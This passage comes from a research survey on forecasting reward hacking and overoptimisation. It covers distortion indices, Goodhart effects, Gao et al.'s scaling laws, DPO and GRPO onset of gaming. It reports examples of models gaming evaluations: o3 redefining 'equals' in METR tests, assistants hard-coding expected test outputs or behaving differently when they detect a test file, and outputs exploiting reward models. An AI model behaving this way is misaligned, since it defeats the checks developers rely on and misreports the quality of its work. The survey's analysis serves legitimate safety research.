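Wang and Huang offer one, which they call the distortion index. Their designer gives each aspect of quality a true weight w. The evaluation gives the aspects it measures a reward weight r, and gives the others nothing. The system has partly absorbed the designer's goal and partly chases the score. A number λ between 0 and 1 says how much the score drives it. On a measured aspect, the weight that drives the system is therefore λr + (1 − λ)w, and on an unmeasured one it is only (1 − λ)w. Dividing by the true weight gives the index D:

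measured aspect: D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

unmeasured aspect: D = 1 − λ

If λ is 0, every index equals 1 and the evaluation distorts nothing. As λ approaches 1, the system's effort on unmeasured aspects disappears.

Suppose a coding assistant's programs should be readable, work on ordinary inputs and work on unusual ones. The designer cares equally about all three, so each has a true weight of 1/3. The evaluation gives readability a weight of 0.35 and ordinary inputs 0.65, and never tests unusual inputs. With λ = 0.5, readability has D = 0.5 × (0.35 ÷ 0.333) + 0.5 = 1.025.

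To get from weights to behaviour, we assume that quality is the square root of effort, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the last. The system does best when the last unit of effort gains the same amount on every aspect, which happens when effort is proportional to the square of the driving weight. The driving weights are 0.342, 0.492 and 0.167, and their squares are 0.117, 0.242 and 0.028. Dividing each square by their total, 0.386, gives each aspect's share of effort.

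| Aspect | Reward weight | Index | Ideal effort | Actual effort | Quality, as a share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.35 | 1.025 | 33% | 30% | 95% |
| Ordinary inputs | 0.65 | 1.475 | 33% | 63% | 137% |
| Unusual inputs | None | 0.5 | 33% | 7% | 46% |

Overall quality, measured with the designer's own weights, is 93% of the ideal. (This is the cosine of Baker's angle between the true weights and the weights that drive the system, here about 22 degrees.) The total is high even though the assistant handles unusual inputs less than half as well as it should.

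Readability is a surprise. Its index is above 1, and Wang and Huang's Corollary 1(b) states that a measured aspect with an index above 1 receives more effort than the ideal. In the example it receives less. The mistake is easy to make. Effort is limited, so an aspect gains only if its weight has risen by more than the competition for effort has. Let μ be the value of one more unit of effort, calculated once with the driving weights (μ*) and once with the true weights (μ^FB, for "first best"). The correct condition is:

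effort rises above the ideal if and only if D > μ*/μ^FB

In the example, μ* is 0.3107 and μ^FB is 0.2887, so the threshold is 1.076. Readability, at 1.025, is below it. With square-root production and equal true weights, the threshold is the root mean square of the indices, so an analyst can calculate it from the same numbers.

Much of the claim still holds after the correction. The threshold always lies between the lowest and highest index, because effort can't rise on every aspect or fall on every aspect when the total is fixed. So as long as every aspect gets some effort, the aspect with the highest index gains effort and the one with the lowest loses it, whatever the exact relation between effort and quality. The analyst can make these two predictions without knowing λ, because the order of the indices depends only on r/w.

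Aspects in the middle are harder to forecast. In the example, readability gains effort if λ is below about 0.16 and loses it if λ is higher. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. This requires training the system first, so the estimate can be made before deployment but not before optimisation.

The index should also be read as a change relative to the ideal. According to Corollary 1(a), an aspect with a higher index receives more effort than one with a lower index, but this holds only if their true weights are equal. An aspect that matters six times as much as another can have a lower index and still get most of the effort.

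The index also depends on the units of r and w, so a value above 1 means little until someone has fixed a common scale for them. A reward model's score has no natural scale, since doubling every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. In the example, doubling the reward weights while holding λ at 0.5 would raise the index for readability to 1.55 but lower its share of effort to 28%.

Finally, the model assumes that the designer places some positive value on every aspect. This excludes the old exam papers, and also a coding assistant that writes the expected test outputs into its code, because these activities raise the score but are worth nothing. When w is zero, the index is undefined. Wang and Huang give wordiness as an example of an aspect with an index above 1, because evaluations reward length while the designer wants concise answers. But if the designer dislikes length, w is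 negative and the formula gives an index below 1. Baker's angle can handle worthless and harmful activities, so an analyst who suspects that kind of gaming would do better to use the angle or the difference between r and w.

### Whether more tools mean thinner coverage

Wang and Huang also make a prediction about agents, meaning systems that use tools such as a browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent may pass the wrong output from one to the other. If a fraction α of pairs interact, T tools bring at least this many aspects:

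T + α × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of T. Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each aspect uses at least a fixed amount of the budget, and that the budget grows more slowly than T². Under these assumptions, the measured share of quality shrinks towards zero as T grows. With α at 0.2 and a budget of one check per tool, the checks cover 53% of the aspects for 10 tools, 9% for 100 and 1% for 1,000.

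The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on α staying fixed. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by arguing that if α were zero, the tools would be fully independent and there would be no point in combining them. But there is a middle case, in which each tool interacts with five others, however many tools there are. Combining the tools is still useful, but the number of aspects is then 3.5 times the number of tools, so one check per tool covers 29% of the aspects at any size. Whether real tool sets look like this is an empirical question. A calendar and a chemistry database probably interact little, while a command line interacts with almost everything.

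The assumption about evaluation effort is also doubtful, because one test of a finished task can catch mistakes in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however many things affect the score. That reply doesn't fit their own model. The coding assistant's evaluation also produces one score, and they would count it as covering two aspects because both affect the score. If a single score always counted as one dimension, nearly every reward model in use would be one-dimensional, with or without tools. An overall score makes it harder to tell which aspect went wrong in a given run, but over thousands of runs training can still respond to everything that affects the score.

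Thin coverage also doesn't always mean severe gaming. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but their main theorem only proves that some distortion exists. In the square-root model, with λ at 0.5, equal true weights, and reward weights equal to the true weights on whatever the evaluation measures, the system loses 5% of the ideal quality when the evaluation measures half of the aspects, but only 0.5% when it measures 1% of them. The loss is smaller in the second case because the few measured aspects take up little of the system's effort, and its own grasp of the goal governs the rest.

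The result reverses if the reward weights must add up to 1, so that fewer measured aspects share the same total reward. The loss is then 11% with half of the aspects measured and 80% with 1% measured. This constraint may be closer to practice, since developers often rescale rewards to a standard range during training. So the argument also needs a premise about how heavily the remaining measurements are weighted.

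Wang and Huang suggest a good test, which is to give the same model tool sets of different sizes and measure its quality on aspects that the evaluation ignores. They leave this and other checks of their predictions for future work. For now, a forecaster has reason to look for unmeasured interactions whenever a developer adds tools, but no basis for predicting a rate of gaming from the number of tools.

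### From an index to a procedure

In Wang and Huang's procedure for assessing a metric, an analyst lists the aspects of quality, asks experts or users how much each one matters, finds out how strongly the reward model responds to each, and ranks the aspects by their indices. The developer then adds monitoring where the index is very high or very low, or changes the reward model.

The experts' answers can easily determine the ranking. If the reward weight on conciseness is 0.2 and the experts put its true weight anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio r/w could be anywhere from 1 to 2. An analyst can at least recompute the ranking across the experts' range of answers and report only the predictions that stay the same.

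*reward-lens* implements part of this in software, but its distortion index measures how poorly the evaluation probes cover each aspect, whereas Wang and Huang's index divides a reward weight by a true weight. The library's index can therefore be used to predict neglect, but not to predict that a system will overdo flattery because the reward model overvalues it. The scales also run in opposite directions, so the most neglected aspects have the highest index in the library and the lowest in Wang and Huang's version.

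Neither work tests whether its index predicts later gaming. The library's documentation proposes a way to do so. A researcher would train a reward model with one aspect of quality deliberately left out of the evaluation, compute the index, train a system against that reward model, and see whether the predicted aspect gets worse. The library's author, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, calls this the boldest test the library makes possible but has not run it.

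Success would be encouraging, but the experiment is fairly easy to pass. The researcher knows which aspect is missing, and so would anyone who read the list of probes. With four aspects, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. A harder test would use several reward models that each partly cover every aspect, and compare how well the index and a panel of experts who see the same metric predict the order of the losses.

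Nadaf tested whether examining the inside of a reward model shows what it responds to, and the main result was negative. The two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 64 main components, two in each of 32 layers. Each component adds to an internal state, and the model calculates its score from the final state. A method called attribution can therefore divide the score exactly into the components' contributions. A second method, patching, tests what a component does by replacing its activity on a good answer with its activity on a bad one and measuring how far the score moves.

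If attribution identified the parts that matter, attribution and patching would rank the components similarly. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For helpfulness in Skywork, the largest contributions came from the last three layers, but patching had its largest effects in the first two. According to Nadaf, the later parts are partly redundant, so others compensate when one changes, but nothing downstream can repair damage to the earliest layers. The mismatch was large, although the exact correlations mean little because the comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three aspects per model.

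This is a reason to be wary of reading reward weights off a model's internals, but it doesn't refute Wang and Huang's index, which concerns how the score responds to an aspect of the answer, not which component contributes to it. Other results in the same paper support this caution. When Nadaf pushed Skywork's internal state in a direction associated with agreement, verbosity or confidence, the score rose. But when the library compared pairs of written answers, Skywork scored the sycophantic, longer and more confident versions lower. Agreement is not the same as sycophancy, and each comparison used only two or three pairs. Even so, an analyst looking for the reward weight on length would get a positive number from one tool and a negative number from the other.

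The second kind of measurement seems safer for a forecast. It changes the aspect in real answers, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and records the change in score. Wang and Huang allow for this method when a reward model's internals are hidden, and it is probably the better choice when they are visible too, with hundreds of pairs of answers per aspect.

### Aspects nobody listed

The index ranks only the aspects on the analyst's list, and the list also determines what counts as measured. Suppose the analyst of the coding assistant had listed "correctness" as a single aspect. Visible tests measure correctness, so it would count as a measured aspect with an index of about 0.99, and the analyst would get no warning about unusual inputs. All unmeasured aspects have the same index, 1 − λ, so an analyst who lists ten of them learns that the system will neglect all ten, but not which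 it will neglect most relative to the ideal.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of aspects is subjective, but reply that their results require only that the evaluation cover fewer aspects than exist. This is a fair defence of the theorem, because the theorem doesn't depend on how quality is divided up. It helps a forecaster much less, because a forecaster wants to know which aspects of quality will suffer.

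It is much easier to list the aspects of good work than the ways to game a metric. Someone who lists "works on inputs outside the visible tests" has covered the assistant that hard-codes the expected outputs, even if they never thought of hard-coding. The same entry covers an assistant that recognises the test file and behaves differently when it sees it. Records of past gaming can supply more entries. Leaving an aspect off the list may also do less damage than it seems, because effort on one aspect often helps another. For example, careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence, so rewarding one partly protects the other. Wang and Huang note that this weakens the distortion but does not remove it.

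The reply works less well when the system can interfere with the measurement. In METR's tests, for example, o3 wrote a program that redefined "equals". An analyst would have listed the correctness of the output as measured, since the scorer checked it directly, so the index would have given no warning. Wang and Huang's main model assumes that the agent takes the evaluation as given, and they offer only conjectures about agents capable enough to degrade it.

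So an index of this kind is best used to check a list that people have already thought hard about. It can show them that an item they care about isn't rewarded, but it can't add items to the list.

### Correlations that fail once they carry a reward

People often choose a metric because it has tracked the goal in the past, when people had no reason to game it. Rewarding the metric can change the behaviour that produced this correlation. Sloof and van Praag give the example of a company that finds client satisfaction to be a good guide to how much its sales staff contribute. Once the company pays staff for satisfying clients, they can do so by selling at low prices or giving products away.

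*A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) compares the association between a metric and the goal before and after an organisation starts rewarding the metric. If the correlation falls, the metric is distorted, though people may only be working on useful things in the wrong proportions. If the covariance also falls, and the organisation hasn't weakened its incentives overall, the model implies gaming, meaning effort that raises the metric and harms the goal.

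They applied the test to agencies running job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which rewarded training centres for how participants fared in the labour market at or shortly after the end of training. The results were consistent with distortion, though Sloof and van Praag describe them as weak support. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the programme's short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-run effects on participants. But they also found that one feared form of gaming, in which centres pick the applicants most likely to do well anyway, caused only small gains or losses in efficiency. A metric can therefore be a poor guide to the goal even if some of the predicted ways of gaming it do little harm.

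Sloof and van Praag tested Economic Value Added, a measure of company profit after a charge for the capital employed. Many US firms began basing executive pay on it in the mid-1990s. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a firm is most likely to adopt the measure when it happens to track the firm's value unusually well. The correlation between the measure and the firm's value would then tend to fall even if nobody gamed the measure. So they compared adopters with similar firms that hadn't adopted it, and still found distortion and gaming. They add that the measure may be less distorted than most alternatives.

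An AI metric has the same weakness. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires a metric to correlate with the goal only in the behaviour of a reference system, usually the one that exists before optimisation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the metric and the goal can therefore differ by any amount on actions the reference system never takes, which are the actions an optimiser might discover.

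Even among familiar actions, the correlation guarantees less as behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement in the goal. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and optimisation raises the average metric score by one standard deviation. If χ² measures how far the mix of actions has moved from the reference system's, the goal improves by at least this many of its own standard deviations:

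0.9 − 0.436 × √(χ² − 1)

The guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when χ² is 2, but the bound falls to −0.41 when χ² is 10, so the system could have become worse despite the same rise in the metric. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual result could be much better.

A defender of the structural position can answer that the angle and the index depend on what would raise the score, whether or not anyone has done it yet, and not on past correlations. Before the company paid its first bonus, an analyst could have asked what else satisfies clients and thought of low prices. This is a strong answer for simple metrics whose rules anyone can read.

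It is weaker for learned reward models, because the weight they give to an aspect can change with the answer. A reward model might favour more detail in short answers and less in long ones. Wang and Huang extend their index to such cases by using the weights at the point the system reaches after optimisation, but nobody knows that point in advance. Measuring the weights on current answers assumes that optimisation won't change them.

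According to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), the performance measures of the US job-training programme evolved partly by trial and error, as the federal agency set measures and local managers learned to game them. An AI developer can go through the first rounds of that process before release by briefly training a small model against the metric, having people judge samples of its answers from before and after the training, and checking whether the metric still tracks their judgement.

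## Predicting how far a reward model can be optimised before it misleads

Human ratings of samples from before and after training show whether a metric still tracks quality at one level of optimisation pressure. Forecasting what happens at ten times that pressure requires measurements at many levels and a formula for extrapolating from them, but collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model instead of human judges. Much of the later work on forecasting the effects of optimisation pressure builds on their experiment.

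### An experiment with a known goal

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so nobody can see exactly where a reward model's score stops tracking it.

The OpenAI team avoided this problem by choosing a goal it could measure. It took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. The team used this model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. The smaller models' scores served as the metric. The team optimised a language model for each smaller model's score, without using the gold reward, and recorded both the metric and the gold reward throughout.

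It used two kinds of optimisation, *best-of-n sampling* and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the one with the highest metric score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

One of the questions was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the metric and 0.48 on the gold reward. With n = 100, the winning answer was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the metric and −0.34 on the gold reward. Single questions are noisy, but on average over many questions, the metric kept rising as n grew, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The stage after the gold reward peaks is called *overoptimisation*.

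The team measured optimisation pressure by *KL divergence*, or how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model. To calculate it, take each answer the optimised model gives, find the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and average the results. For example, a model that now gives only the better half of its old answers has made each of them twice as likely, so its KL is log 2, or 0.69. (All logarithms here are natural.) Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula:

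KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ten answers give a KL of 1.4, and a thousand give 5.9.

### Two curves and their peaks

The gold reward followed simple curves when the team plotted it against the square root of the KL, written d:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, with the starting model at zero. Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly that benefit declines. The team fitted both coefficients separately for each method, so a β of 0.2 means different things in the two formulas.

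At the peak the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, which gives the position and height of the peak:

d = α/(2β), R = α²/(4β)

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so:

d = exp(α/β − 1), R = βd

For example, in best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value, when d = 2.5 (a KL of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400). It then falls slowly. It is still 1.16 at n = 60,000, and would return to zero only at about 200 billion answers per question.

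A small error in β moves the peak a long way. If β is 0.22, the best n is about 475, and if it is 0.18, about 6,100. But the curve is so flat near the top that a developer who used 1,400 answers would lose only about 1% of the possible gain in either case. A forecast can therefore misplace the peak badly and still be a good guide to how hard to optimise.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the coefficients, so it is even harder to locate. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it is at a KL of 7.4. If the true β were 10% higher or lower, the peak would be at 5.1 or 11.5, but stopping at 7.4 would again lose only about 2% of the gain.

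### How well the curves predicted new data

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. It then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold reward well. Such advance predictions are rare in research on metric gaming. The extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold rise in n suggests, because d grew by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The team also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to early data and extended the curve to later data, but it had already seen the later data when it chose the formula. That formula also can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives the team tried without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

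The metric's own score was harder to predict. It looked like a straight line in d, but a straight-line fit worked poorly, and the team's other fits underestimated the score at high KL. A developer can forecast how quality will change but can't reliably forecast the metric's score, which is the only score they see during ordinary training.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward models grew. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small reward models and extend the trend to a larger one. More comparison data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the results substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

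Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, though the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence that a larger model is no better at exploiting a reward model.

KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and it also reached a higher peak at equal metric scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains why KL distance alone can't rank methods by vulnerability. A model can move a long way in a direction where the metric is accurate, or move slightly and land on a nearby exploit. A peak fitted for one method is therefore a poor guide to where another will peak.

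Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through optimisation. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds produce k copies of the curve's rising part placed end to end, and the peak is k times as high. The OpenAI team expected this pattern to fail beyond some number of rounds and left testing it to future work.

### Why noise alone can't produce a peak

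A simple formula gives the size of the regressional effect, in which high scores partly reflect luck. When the goal and the error follow independent bell curves centred on zero, the expected goal is a fixed share of the score:

expected goal = score × Var(goal) / [Var(goal) + Var(error)]

This follows from the standard rule for predicting one normally distributed variable from another, which divides their covariance by the predictor's variance. Here the covariance between goal and score is Var(goal), because the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a third of the goal's variance, the expected goal is 75% of the score.

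Noise of this kind makes the goal rise more slowly than the score, but never makes it fall. The gold reward in the experiment did fall, so noise can't have been the only cause. The OpenAI team suggested that regressional effects lower α, while β comes mostly from extremal effects, as optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This fits the finding that larger reward models have a lower β, since they might score unfamiliar answers more accurately, but the experiment didn't separate the causes.

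### How much optimisation the data can support

The OpenAI team found no neat rule linking its coefficients to the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They treat optimisation as a choice among answers whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain over the starting model is then at most roughly:

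σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

The KL budget K limits how selective the model can be. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The amount of comparison data limits how well the reward model can choose answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question, and they contain no information about any others. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

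This suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, while a larger one lets the model move further than the data can guide it. For best-of-n sampling, KL is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The rule is a better guide to how fast the budget should grow than to how large it should be. The method that Aouad and colleagues constructed to achieve the gain uses √M instead of M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the rule gives an n of about 1,500 using √M and about 815,000 using M. In practice, p is also unknown. In the formula, the gain stops growing once K passes log(pM) but never falls, so a forecaster who wants to know how much damage further optimisation would do still needs something like β.

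Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on M. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n.

For the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) wasn't statistically significant. The two are hard to tell apart because they are almost proportional over this range. For the larger reward models with clean data, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the variation explained by √(log M) fell to between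 94.7% and 96.3%.

Returns on data diminish quickly. With p = 1, the theoretical limit grows in proportion to √(log M), so increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a model whose parameters change during optimisation. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

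### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Overoptimisation might seem less likely with these methods because the model has no separate score to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL settings. How often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than a human-written one served as the gold reward. Quality generally rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose KL limits, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The main exception was the largest model trained with IPO, which showed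 little or no decline.

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. It has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The training objective only requires the model to treat A and B equally. The model can do so by giving each half of the probability, or by giving almost all of it to C, which appears in neither comparison. With real language, the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many answers, like C, are never compared with anything.

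The reinforcement learning curve from the OpenAI experiment fitted the GPT-4 results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so these data don't show which formula to use. The choice matters for extrapolation because the best-of-n curve returns to the starting quality at 4 times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at 7.4 times. The researchers also fitted the curve to results they already had, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

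The usual training statistics did not show when a model had been over-optimised. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. A developer using these methods therefore needs an outside judge even to detect the peak in quality, let alone forecast it.

### When the curve has a different shape

An imperfect metric doesn't always produce a peak in true quality. Wahi gives the example of a metric that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so more sampling never lowers true quality on average.

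*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four ways quality can change as n grows in best-of-n sampling. It can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Plotting the true quality of all of a model's answers against their rank by metric score shows which pattern applies. A large n selects answers from the very top of the ranking, so if quality falls as the score rises there, enough sampling will lower quality, however accurate the metric is elsewhere.

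In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the metric match the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. If a metric is wrong in this way about its top 5% of answers, a random sample of 20 will contain only one from that group on average. But the highest-scoring of 14 answers will come from that group about half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 will do so 92% of the time. A metric's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be on the answers it selects.

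Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the best-of-n curve can turn at most once, which would mean that a developer who had found a peak could stop looking. The theorem is too strong. Let u be an answer's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, and suppose its quality is 27u − 48u² + 25u³. The average of uᵏ for the best of n answers is n/(n + k), so the expected quality is:

27n/(n + 1) − 48n/(n + 2) + 25n/(n + 3)

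This rises from 3.75 at n = 1 to 4.0 at n = 2, falls to 3.78 at n = 10, and then climbs back towards 4. The claim holds if the plot of quality against rank turns at most once. That may be common, but a developer would have to check it.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the best n from a sample of answers that have both a metric score and a true score. It doesn't need a formula like the OpenAI team's. But it can't reliably assess values of n far larger than the sample size, because the sample would contain too few of the extreme answers that get selected at those values.

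### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often limit KL to keep a model close to the answers on which its reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the metric's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose a model starts giving answers with an error above 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, even if its answers are no better. The cost in KL depends on how likely such answers were to begin with:

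| Chance of an error above x | KL cost of errors above 1,000, one time in 100 | KL cost of errors above 1,000,000, one time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ˣ (light-tailed) | About 10 | About 10 |

If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the model can raise its score by the same amount with less and less KL divergence by producing outputs with rarer and more extreme errors. Its score can then become huge even though its outputs are no better and it has hardly moved from its starting point. A forecast based on KL would not detect this.

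Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal itself has no upper limit, loosening the KL limit lets the goal grow without bound. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have increased KL by 13.35 and the average score by less than 0.03.

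Light tails should have prevented overoptimisation, yet the gold reward in the OpenAI experiment fell. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model also tend to be bad. One of their examples shows how much independence matters. The goal follows a standard bell curve, and the metric is exact except for answers whose quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error that averages zero. The metric is right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so expected quality never rises far. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, since answers near the top of that range need slightly less luck.)

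In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study cases where the metric's error depends on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the metric harder keeps improving the goal, even when the goal and error are correlated. They call this case benign, although the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero among the selected answers. Losing that correlation among top-scoring answers therefore doesn't show that further optimisation is harmful.

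In their other, opposite case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is close to zero, its minimum. In one version, selecting answers that score above 100 reduces the goal's average from 1 to about 0.0001. With a somewhat lighter tail, it falls to about 0.000001. Lighter tails are usually safer, but here they make the outcome worse because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad answer. A forecaster who measures only the tail of the metric's scores could miss this.

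### What a gold reward leaves out

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict how far a general-purpose AI can be optimised before its reward model misleads. They reason that the mathematical results all depend on how the reward model's error is distributed, which nobody can know because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

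The gold-reward experiments find the breaking point only relative to a substitute for the true goal, usually another model. That substitute can be unreliable. In the riddle example with n = 30,000, the winning answer described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". Wahi recommends that researchers say what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth.

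Errors that the metric and the gold model share can make the forecast peak too late. If both overvalue confident answers, for example, optimisation can raise both scores even if quality falls, and the experiment will record an improvement. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, if a shared error hides a further quality loss of 0.05d², the real β is 0.25 and quality peaks at d = 2, which is an n of about 150 instead of 1,400. A developer can reduce this risk by having people check a few hundred answers near the forecast peak, or by using a gold model with different training data.

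The forecasts are still useful despite Maier and colleagues' argument. If quality falls after 1,400 answers even according to a judge that shares some of the metric's errors, a developer has good reason to stop by then. But the curve can't justify going that far, especially with a system that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

The curves predict how much quality will be lost, but not what form the gaming will take. The OpenAI team could not have used α or β to predict that its model would answer a riddle with a tornado. A developer who already suspects a particular form of gaming can measure it at each level of KL, as Rafailov and colleagues did with length. Their smaller models relied on length more than the larger ones did. But when they added a penalty for long summaries, quality still peaked and then declined, so the model must have been losing quality in other ways too.

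## Predicting when gaming will take over a training run

Overoptimisation curves describe the average quality of a model's answers at a given level of optimisation pressure. But when developers reward a model for passing automatic tests, gaming often begins as one rare behaviour and spreads to most answers within a few dozen training steps. Developers then want to predict the *onset*, the first step at which gaming passes a stated share of outputs, usually half. A developer who expects onset around step 300 can stop at step 250, or change the training plan before paying for the run. Before training, developers can measure how often the model already games the metric, or simulate the run. During training, they can also track the probability of rare exploits and test what the model has learned about its grader.

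### How reinforcement learning amplifies a rare behaviour

Most experiments on the onset of gaming use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and an automatic checker scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. It weights each answer by its *advantage*, which is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

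Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantage when answers simply pass or fail. If a share p of them passes, the average score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so:

passing answer: √((1 − p)/p)

failing answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

If one answer in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26. If half pass, the advantages are 1 and −1. A passing answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when passes are rare. Mroueh also proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the pass rate settles above its starting level.

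Mroueh was interested in correct answers, but the formula depends only on whether the checker accepts an answer. On a hard problem, an answer that games the tests may be the only one of 16 to pass, so it gets the full 3.9. On an easier problem where seven honest answers also pass, the gaming answer gets only 1, and training reinforces each honest answer just as strongly.

A simple model shows why a takeover can look sudden. Suppose each training step adds a fixed amount k to the logarithm of the odds of gaming. If gaming starts at a rate p₀, it reaches half of all answers after this many steps:

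t = log((1 − p₀)/p₀) / k

With k = 0.23, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 9% after 10 steps, 50% after 20 and 91% after 30. But training can reinforce only what the model writes. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of responses appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 responses, so its growth may start late.

### Before training: measure the starting rate

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test of how well the starting rate predicts onset. The company had a 1-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest. Without telling the model, it added a reward for stories containing a particular word, then repeated the experiment with different words.

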